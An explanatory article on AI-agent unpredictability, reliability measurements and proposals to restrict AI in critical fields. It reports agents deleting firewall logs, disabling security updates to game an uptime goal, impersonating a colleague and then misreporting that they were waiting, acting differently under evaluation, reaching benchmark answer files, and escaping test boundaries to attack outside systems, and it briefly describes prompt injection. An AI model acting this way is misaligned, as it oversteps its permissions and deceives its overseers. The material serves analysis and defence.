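# The Unpredictability of AI Agents and Proposals to Restrict AI in Critical Fields

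## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with little or no human involvement. Companies and governments use agents to write code, handle customer requests and maintain computers. All the major US banks use them in areas such as payments and wealth management, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. Some researchers and commentators say that nobody can predict what an agent will do next or which systems it will damage. They conclude that governments and large organisations should restrict AI in energy, banking, health care, defence and other fields where a failure would be serious.

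### An agent that installs patches

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that security agencies in five countries issued in May 2026, gives the example of an agent that installs patches, the small updates that close security holes in software, on a company's computers. Such an agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model by itself only produces text. Tools turn some of that text into commands, for instance to list the machines on the network or to start an installer. Memory holds a record of earlier steps and their results. Privileges are the technical permissions that determine what the agent can read, change or trigger.

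The agent works in a loop. A tool returns a list of computers, forty of which lack the patch. The model receives this list, the goal and the record so far, and chooses an action, perhaps installing the patch on the first machine. The tool executes the command and returns a confirmation or an error message, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the job is finished or the agent reaches a preset limit. One complete attempt is called a run.

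In the agencies' scenario, the company has given the agent write access to the whole file system. An insider who is not in the IT group asks it to apply the patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, records of network traffic that an investigator would want after a break-in. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. It has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, because it followed a plain-English request and its privileges allowed both actions.

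An ordinary patching script could not have done this, because it contains no command for deleting logs. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, contrast agents with older automation such as trading bots and ad-buying platforms, which had fixed objectives and a tightly bounded set of actions. An observer could mostly list, at design time, what such a program might do and how it might fail. An agent picks its tools and works out the intermediate steps as it goes, so nobody can list all its possible actions beforehand. Tang and Saadé note that some practitioners also use "agent" for products that run a language model through steps a programmer has laid down, and these can behave much like conventional software. The argument about unpredictability is about agents that choose their own steps.

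A chatbot may contain the same model as an agent, but it cannot act on other systems, so a wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. The United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* illustrates the difference with an agent asked to find an old email. The search fails, so the agent rewrites its search script. The script needs a missing component, so the agent installs it. The component conflicts with something else, so the agent alters another part of the computer's set-up. It may end by reinstalling the entire system without asking. Each step looks reasonable given the one before, but together they go far beyond finding an email.

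### The argument in four steps

The argument has no canonical text. Assembled from the people who make it, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot foresee an agent's next action.
2. People cannot foresee which systems that action will damage.
3. In critical fields, such damage is grave or irreversible.
4. Governments and large organisations should therefore restrict the use of AI in those fields.

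NDTV Profit's October 2026 column *The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent* contains most of these elements. An agent told to maximise returns may take risks its operators never intended, and one defending a network may disrupt the systems it is meant to protect. The column recommends more freedom for AI in low-stakes, reversible tasks and tighter limits where decisions affect rights, livelihoods or safety.

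The conclusion follows from the premises only with a further principle, roughly that people should not give the power to do grave harm to something whose conduct they cannot foresee. Most versions of the argument do not state this principle. In defence, however, a body of law contains something close to it, and the International Committee of the Red Cross bases its case on that law in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

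The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Its sensors trigger a strike when something matches a general target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Humanitarian law makes commanders responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, they must judge every strike it might make across the whole area and period in which it is active. They cannot do this if they cannot sufficiently understand or predict the weapon's effects. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons, along with those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its definition also covers weapons without AI, such as landmines, where the uncertainty is about who will step on them.

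### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

Premises 1 and 2 both rest on the idea of unpredictability, and people use that word for at least four different things.

Sometimes "unpredictable" means that an agent gives different results on the same task. With identical instructions, it may succeed one day and fail the next, or succeed both times by different routes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the opposite quality consistency, and notes that engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat high variance as a problem even when average performance is acceptable. Low consistency supports premise 1 most directly, because an observer cannot tell from one run what the next will look like. But a consistent agent can still perform badly, for example by failing a task every time.

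A different complaint is that nobody can identify the failures in advance. Suppose the patching agent fails on five computers in every hundred. If these are always the five with an old operating system, a technician can patch them by hand and leave the other ninety-five to the agent. If they could be any five, someone has to check all hundred, even though the failure rate is the same. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) makes the corresponding distinction between reliability, meaning how often a system fails, and predictability, meaning how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Rabanser and colleagues apply the idea to the agent's stated confidence. They say it should succeed on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence, so that a user can tell when to step in. This sense also supports premise 1, though here people fail to foresee when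 the agent will fail, and they may know its usual behaviour quite well.

In the third meaning, people know the agent's goal, and may be confident that it will reach it, but cannot predict how. The security agencies' example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require a reboot. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way its author did not intend. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes the strongest version of the claim and offers a proof that such prediction is impossible for a superintelligence. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible even for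 these systems. He also sees the pattern in narrow systems, since the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win but not its individual moves. Unexpected methods support premise 1 and to some extent premise 2, because a method that nobody considered may also affect systems that nobody considered.

Finally, "unpredictable" can describe effects that spread between systems, which arise more from the connections between those systems than from any one agent's choice. In another of the agencies' scenarios, several agents divide up planning, information retrieval and execution. A small coordination flaw makes them plan the same work repeatedly, which strains the computers they run on. Some components fail, an agent fills the gap with invented output, and later agents accept it as true. This kind of unpredictability is the main support for premise 2, and it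 does not depend on any agent behaving oddly by itself. The NDTV Profit column describes an imagined crisis in which thousands of agents each do exactly what their designers intended.

None of the four has any bearing on premise 3, which depends on the place where the agent works.

### What counts as a critical field

In this argument, a critical field is an area where failure can kill people, cut off basic services or cause large financial losses. Governments use narrower terms for their own purposes, and these terms differ from one another.

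Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, the official list from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), names 16 sectors, including energy, financial services, health care, water, the defence industry, commercial facilities, and food and agriculture. A definition this wide is hard to apply. An early federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. The Congressional Research Service describes a partial shift since then from protecting individual assets to keeping functions such as electricity supply going when some assets fail.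 CISA is also changing its approach. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, its acting director, Nick Andersen, wants to focus less on whole industries and more on specific systems whose disruption would do the most harm, such as power grid connections or health care databases.

The European Union's AI Act defines its infrastructure category by what the AI does. The category covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The Act classes such systems as "high-risk", which imposes legal duties but does not ban them. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a narrow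 gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once to fall within it. The Act's list of high-risk areas, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, also includes biometric identification and education, where a failure would rarely interrupt essential supplies such as water.

The definition matters a good deal for premise 4. A rule for the whole US financial services sector would cover an agent that books meeting rooms at a bank, while a rule for safety components would exclude an agent authorized to approve a power company's payments.

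### Kinds of use restriction

"Restrict" is as elastic as "unpredictable". A use restriction is a rule on where or how people may use AI, and the proposals fall into five kinds:

- A ban: nobody may use agents, or some class of them, in the field.
- Confinement to low-risk tasks: agents may work in the field, but only where a mistake costs little.
- Limits on privileges: the organisation keeps down what an agent can read, change or trigger.
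- Human approval: a person must accept an action before the agent carries it out.
- Certification before use: the agent must pass an assessment against a set standard before deployment, meaning its use for real work.

Organisations can limit the privileges of one class of agent and ban another. Hindustan Times reports that US banks limit the systems and credentials available to their own agents, and block third-party agents from making transactions inside customer accounts. Third-party agents act for a customer and are not run by the bank.

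Human approval can be weak, where an organisation instructs the agent to ask before it does anything dangerous, or strong, where the system blocks the action until someone accepts it. The United Nations University prefers the strong form because an instruction can become less effective over a long chain of actions. Certification has the longest history outside AI. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires flight-critical software to be deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same result) and aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

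All five apply to organizations that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and grid operators, whereas limits on development apply to the companies that build the models. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) proposes a limit on development. It places agents on a scale of autonomy and concludes that the risks outweigh the benefits at the top of the scale, whatever the field. Someone could accept this and still let hospitals use less autonomous agents, or reject it and still want agents kept out of power stations. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus compares current agents to cars with defective brakes and calls for their withdrawal until their makers can fix them. A recall would stop sales and use in every field, critical or not, but would let the companies continue building agents.

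### Why the argument became prominent in 2026

Concern about unpredictable AI predates commercial AI agents. Yampolskiy's proof dates from 2019, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2026, supporters of the argument gained incidents to cite. The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* recounts that in July and August the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed separate cases in which models had crossed the boundaries of cybersecurity tests and reached real outside systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

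Politicians responded within weeks. In September, *Агентам тестируют границы*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, linked the unpredictable behaviour of advanced agents to calls for stricter control at the United Nations, in Europe and in Australia. By October, more than 20 US state attorneys general had urged Congress to regulate large AI models, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argued at the end of October that competition was driving AI into use faster than anyone could control it. Banks were deploying agents across their businesses while setting up internal teams to study how OpenAI's models had got past their restrictions, although no bank had yet suffered such an incident.

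## Why is it hard to foresee what an agent will do?

Forecasting an agent's next action requires knowing what text the model will produce, what the earlier steps of the run returned, how the agent will interpret its goal, and what the other systems and agents around it are doing. Missing even one of these can make the forecast wrong. Some theorists argue that no amount of knowledge would be enough.

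### Chance

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around the model then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are picked. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same answer.

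A language model often gives different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, describes a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

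The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. In one of the company's demonstrations, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals. A model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny discrepancy can change which one it chooses.

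Thinking Machines found that the order of addition changes because servers process many users' requests together, in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because the cores of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but a chip that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. When the company rewrote the software to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26.

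It hardly matters if a chatbot writes "Queens" in one run and "New York City" in another. But a different token can make an agent run a different command, and that command's output feeds into every later step. Two runs that start the same way can therefore end very differently.

Even a fully deterministic agent may surprise everyone the first time it runs. Determinism makes rehearsals more useful, because an operator can run the agent on a copy of the system and expect the same actions on the real one. But this works only if every input is the same, and an agent's inputs include timestamps, error messages and web pages that change by the hour. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may also behave differently when someone is evaluating them. Small changes of wording matter too. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but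 fails on "end my plan".

Chance does not rule out forecasting either. Someone who had read the 1,000 answers about Feynman could not have been sure which birthplace the next one would give, but could reasonably have offered odds of 100 to 1 that it would be Queens.

### Length

Long tasks are harder to foresee than short ones, partly because each step adds another chance for something unexpected to happen. If each step independently has a 99% chance of going as expected, the chance that all 100 steps of a task do so is about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%.

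*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of making no mistakes falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent with p = 0.99 therefore has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and an agent with p = 0.999 has an even chance of completing 693. Sinha and colleagues regard this as good news, since a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. It is less encouraging for anyone who needs near-certainty, because an agent must get about 99.99% of individual steps right to have a 99% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

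The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration. Real agents depart from them in ways that can make their results better or worse than the calculation implies.

Agents can correct errors. If an agent errs on one step in a hundred but repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 0.37 to 0.90. If it repairs half of them, the chance is about 0.61. But repairs improve the outcome more than they make the agent's actions easier to predict, because an agent that corrects an error has still taken unexpected actions, possibly on systems nobody expected it to touch.

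In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how repair goes wrong in 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. Errors typically entered about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something on the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 31% of all the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the false belief or faulty plan behind it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often repair succeeds. A language model, Anthropic's Claude, labelled the runs, and humans did not systematically check its labels.

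Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

One error can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning, and most of the models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without an error. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the more mistakes the models made. Models that reason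 at length before answering largely avoided this effect. The best of those in the 2025 tests, GPT-5, executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Results from more realistic tasks are harder to interpret. The research organisation METR recorded how long people needed for software and research tasks, and how often agents completed the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results well. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis. If the risk falls as a task proceeds, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time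 are less than one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that such data cannot show whether risk rises or falls within a task. If half of all tasks carried a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%, nearly all the successes among long tasks would be on the easier ones. The overall failure rate would then seem to fall from about 5.5% towards 1%, even though it never changed within any task. Repeated runs of the same task can help to distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk, but only under assumptions that METR's data cannot verify. Under those assumptions, Zhao's estimates for five leading models in one METR release are evidence against a falling risk, while in another release the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. For now, nobody knows whether an operator should worry more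 about the start or the end of a long run.

### Loosely stated goals

Nobody can write down everything they want from an agent. An instruction such as "maximise uptime" specifies one measurable quantity and leaves the rest to common sense.

The agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance that disabled security updates shows how specification gaming works. The administrator presumably wanted a server that was both available and secure, but set a target only for availability. Disabling updates improves availability because it avoids the reboots they require. Randomness plays no part in this, so a perfectly consistent agent could do the same thing every time.

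The administrator could add a rule that updates must stay on, but the agent might then install each update and postpone the reboot indefinitely, leaving many of the patches inactive. Another rule would close that gap, but the agent might then search for a new one. To write a complete list of rules, the administrator would have to think of every route to high uptime, and anyone who could do that would have little trouble predicting the agent. Yampolskiy argues more generally that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are undesirable, mostly because of their side effects.

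The Alex Turner run resembles gaming in some ways. Whoever wrote the task probably did not think to forbid the agent from renaming its own account. But the agent may have been confused rather than gaming the task, and it can be hard for an observer to tell the difference.

A more capable model would not obviously solve the problem. It can better guess what the administrator meant, but it can also find more ways to follow the wording of the instruction without doing what was meant. The agencies' example is hypothetical, and their guidance gives no estimate of how often agents do this.

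### Open environments and other agents

An agent with a browser or an inbox may read anything that anyone has written, and what it reads affects what it does. The chess computer Deep Blue, by contrast, only had to deal with positions on a chessboard. The Australian Signals Directorate notes in its guidance that some tools can send instructions back to the model, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. In a technique known as prompt injection, a criminal can also put instructions in an email to get an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware. Predicting what such an agent will do would require predicting what it will read, including text by people who are trying to change its behaviour.

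Other agents are part of the environment too, and the possible interactions multiply quickly. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost half a million.

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a 2025 article on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, works through an invented disaster in July 2028:

1. A minor bug disrupts a large company that manages internet traffic for many others.
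2. Agents at the affected businesses automatically start up servers at other cloud firms.
3. Agents at those firms treat the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack. They lock out new customers and slow down service for existing ones.
4. Businesses with their own servers switch over to them. Electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts.
5. Millions of self-driving cars that depend on the cloud pull over, and ambulances and fire engines get stuck behind them.
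6. Small investors' trading agents try to exploit the unusual market movements, and the markets have to close.

Every agent in this story does what its owner intended, but together they cause trouble that is hard to foresee. Suppose three cloud firms each run at 60% of capacity. If one fails and its customers move in equal shares to the other two, each of those rises to 90%. If all three had been running at 70%, the remaining two would reach 105% and start turning customers away. The agents and their rules are the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on how busy the firms were before the failure, which no single agent, and perhaps no single person, could see.

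The article presents its scenario as fiction and notes that experts could dispute the details. For example, a utility might leave decisions about blackouts to its staff, which would break the chain at the fourth step. Such a cascade can also happen without AI. The article compares it to a market flash crash, a sudden collapse that trading programs with fixed rules can also cause. AI agents make the problem worse in one respect, because nobody can list their possible responses beforehand.

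### Is prediction impossible in principle?

The obstacles so far are practical ones. Another argument comes from the theory of computation, and would apply however good the engineering became.

The difficulty starts with the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite, running forever if the answer was "stops" and stopping if the answer was "runs forever". In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, such as never harming anyone, no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the program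 has it.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, show that no program can correctly determine whether every other program will cause harm. They describe a program that runs a second program and harms people if the second one ever stops. A perfect harm-checker could tell whether the first program is dangerous, and therefore whether the second one stops, which Turing proved impossible in general. They then assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Checking a superintelligence for harm would then amount to checking all programs, so nobody could guarantee its containment. They accept that engineers could still build approximate checks and make their error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero.

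Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem and Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. Yampolskiy then offers a proof that anyone who could predict a superintelligence would have to be equally intelligent. The proof is doubtful because it treats predicting a decision as equivalent to being able to reach it unaided. A weak chess player can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. At most, the argument supports the claim that people cannot foresee every decision of a system smarter than they are. Yampolskiy separately points out that less capable systems may also surprise people by searching among options that humans handle badly.

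*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably, even when hardware is finite. This only rules out a checker with all three properties at once. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is incomplete, but it could still be right whenever it gave a verdict, and a hospital could refuse any system that the checker failed to clear.

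The main objection to this approach is that engineers do not need to check every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, compares the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, despite Rice's theorem about programs in general. CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence can run any program, arguing that designers could build one that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

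This last reply only partly fits current agents. Many of them write and run code, as the United Nations University's email-searching agent did, so they can in effect run any program they are able to write. An organisation can remove this ability, but the ability is one of the main reasons for using an agent. CSER also concedes that a program whose behaviour is predictable in principle may have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

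Designers can also guarantee a property by construction, so that nobody has to verify it afterwards. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that no procedure can check an arbitrary AI, but argue that developers can assemble provably aligned systems from parts with proven properties. A preprint of the same work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a simple way to do this, using a filter that checks each output before releasing it and replaces any that breaks a rule with a harmless default. The guarantee holds whatever the model produces. In the patching example, a filter that rejected every command to delete a log would have saved the logs without anyone having to predict the insider's request or the agent's response.

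The method requires the model to finish its output, because otherwise the filter would have nothing to examine. Language models do finish, because the software stops them after a fixed number of tokens. But an agent is a model in a loop, and the loop might never end, so Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a set number of steps. The method also requires someone to write a rule that defines harm, which brings back the difficulty of stating goals. And a filter that judges one output at a time can let through a series of commands that each look harmless but do damage together.

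Testing every possible input in advance is unrealistic, because a model whose input is L bits long has 2ᴸ possible inputs. At 300 bits, or fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

Predictability also depends on the level of detail. As a system becomes more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. Yampolskiy discusses this as Vingean uncertainty, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. For example, the stronger a chess engine is, the more confident an observer can be that it will win, even without being able to foresee its moves. Predicting the outcome is enough in chess, because the rules limit the possible moves and an unexpected one harms nobody. An agent told to maximise uptime will probably achieve high uptime, but an administrator also needs to know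 whether it will turn off security updates to do so.

### What engineering can reduce and what it can only bound

Randomness is the easiest cause of unpredictability to deal with. Engineers can turn off sampling and, if they accept slower computation, remove the numerical noise. Identical inputs will then produce identical outputs, though the agent's inputs will still vary.

Engineers can also reduce the errors that accumulate over long runs by using better models, shorter tasks and independent checks. Wang and colleagues estimated that a separate judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have addressed 74% of the failures they studied, and a fixed statement of the task and the permitted actions 67%. Restoring an earlier saved state, a standard remedy in conventional computing, would have sufficed in only 35 of the 95 runs, mainly because the agents would have resumed the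 same faulty plan. These estimates are judgements from reading the records, since nobody re-ran the agents with the controls in place. Even good controls leave some errors, which still accumulate as the number of steps grows.

Careful wording helps when goals are loosely stated, but no one can be sure of finding every loophole, so limiting the damage is more practical. An agent without permission to change the update settings cannot disable updates, however it interprets its instructions. Filters and step limits work the same way. People still cannot foresee the agent's next action, which is premise 1 of the argument for restriction, but these limits weaken premise 2 because they restrict which systems that action can damage.

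Interactions between agents are harder to limit, because the agents may belong to different organisations. A business can cap the number of servers its own agent rents in an emergency, but it cannot control how many servers other businesses' agents rent at the same moment. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* suggests that AI companies test how their models behave together and publish the results, perhaps under government pressure, since they may be reluctant to share data with one another. Such tests could expose some dangerous combinations before deployment, but only those that testers thought to try.

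## How predictable are agents when researchers measure them?

The broadest measurements come from Princeton University, where Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 agents the same tasks repeatedly. The agents ran on models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, the newest in mid-2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks, or standard test sets. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks and excluded the other 24 because they contained errors such as wrong answer keys. In the airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database.

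Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions, at temperature zero where the model had that setting. The researchers then reworded every instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of a real user. They also changed the format of dates and field names in the data and simulated faults in the agents' tools, such as timeouts and server errors.

### What the scores measure

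Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. All their scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Consistency measures how similarly an agent performs across repeated runs of the same task. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, its outcome score for that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall outcome score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does an agent that fails all five, because its outcome never varies. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. The researchers also compare how often the agent uses each type of action in different runs and the order in which it acts.

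Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a ceiling of 1.

Predictability has a narrow meaning in this study. After finishing a task, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether these ratings match the actual success rate. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about its successes than about its failures. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which tasks it failed.

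Safety covers how often an agent breaks set rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how much harm the violations could do. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged both from records of the runs. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would make an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% look better than it is.

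### What has improved and what has not

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online record of the results, gives scores for all 15 agents, and the range is wide on some measures:

| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
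|---|---|---|
| Same outcome in repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy kept after tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |

With five runs per task, an outcome score of 0.87 means that all five runs agreed on roughly 80% to 86% of tasks, while a score of 0.55 means that they agreed on between 30% and 53%. The least accurate agent solved only 16.7% of its tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome score because it failed so consistently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task.

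Rewording requests hurt the agents' performance more than most of the simulated breakdowns did. Some agents that coped with changed data formats lost a fifth or more of their accuracy when the same request was reworded. But the near-perfect scores for handling faults are weaker evidence than they look. In the researchers' published pseudocode, a tool call fails 20% of the time, but the test software retries it up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would therefore see an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

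However, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Most remaining violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that do not.

Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, lagged behind calibration. It improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the tracker solved 80% of its tasks but had a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than chance. An operator could trust such an agent's estimate of its average performance but would still have to check every result. Because the agent rates its confidence after finishing the task, a low rating can prompt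 a check but can't prevent an action the agent has already taken, such as paying a refund.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and agents may look more reliable at temperature zero than at the settings that give the best accuracy. Five runs can also miss inconsistency, since an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a 59% chance of succeeding all five times and appearing perfectly consistent.

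The researchers have had to correct their own work. Their first formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed at all. The 30% to 75% range in their announcement, *New Paper*, is therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, for the models they had tested by then. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from copies online, and they blocked access to both before the final version.

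In late November 2026, the newest models in the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April and May of that year. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the scores may not hold for later models.

The closest Rabanser and colleagues came to testing premise 1, that people cannot foresee an agent's next action, was measuring how much the order of actions varied between runs. Turning one run's list of actions into another's took edits equal to 22% of the longer list's length for the best agents and 42% for the worst. Someone who had watched one run would therefore have a fair idea of the next, but could not rely on it step by step. The mix of actions was more stable than their order, so it would be easier to foresee which tools an agent will use than when it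 will use them. A direct test of the premise, which they did not run, would show people the start of a run and ask them what the agent will do next.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models show a similar gap on much simpler material. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from several companies on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%.

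The same five models got every family right at least once in several attempts, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

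Models fail easy questions less often than these figures suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The exam also involves no tools or sequences of actions. Still, the results show that even models that score near the maximum on one try can be quite inconsistent across repeated tries.

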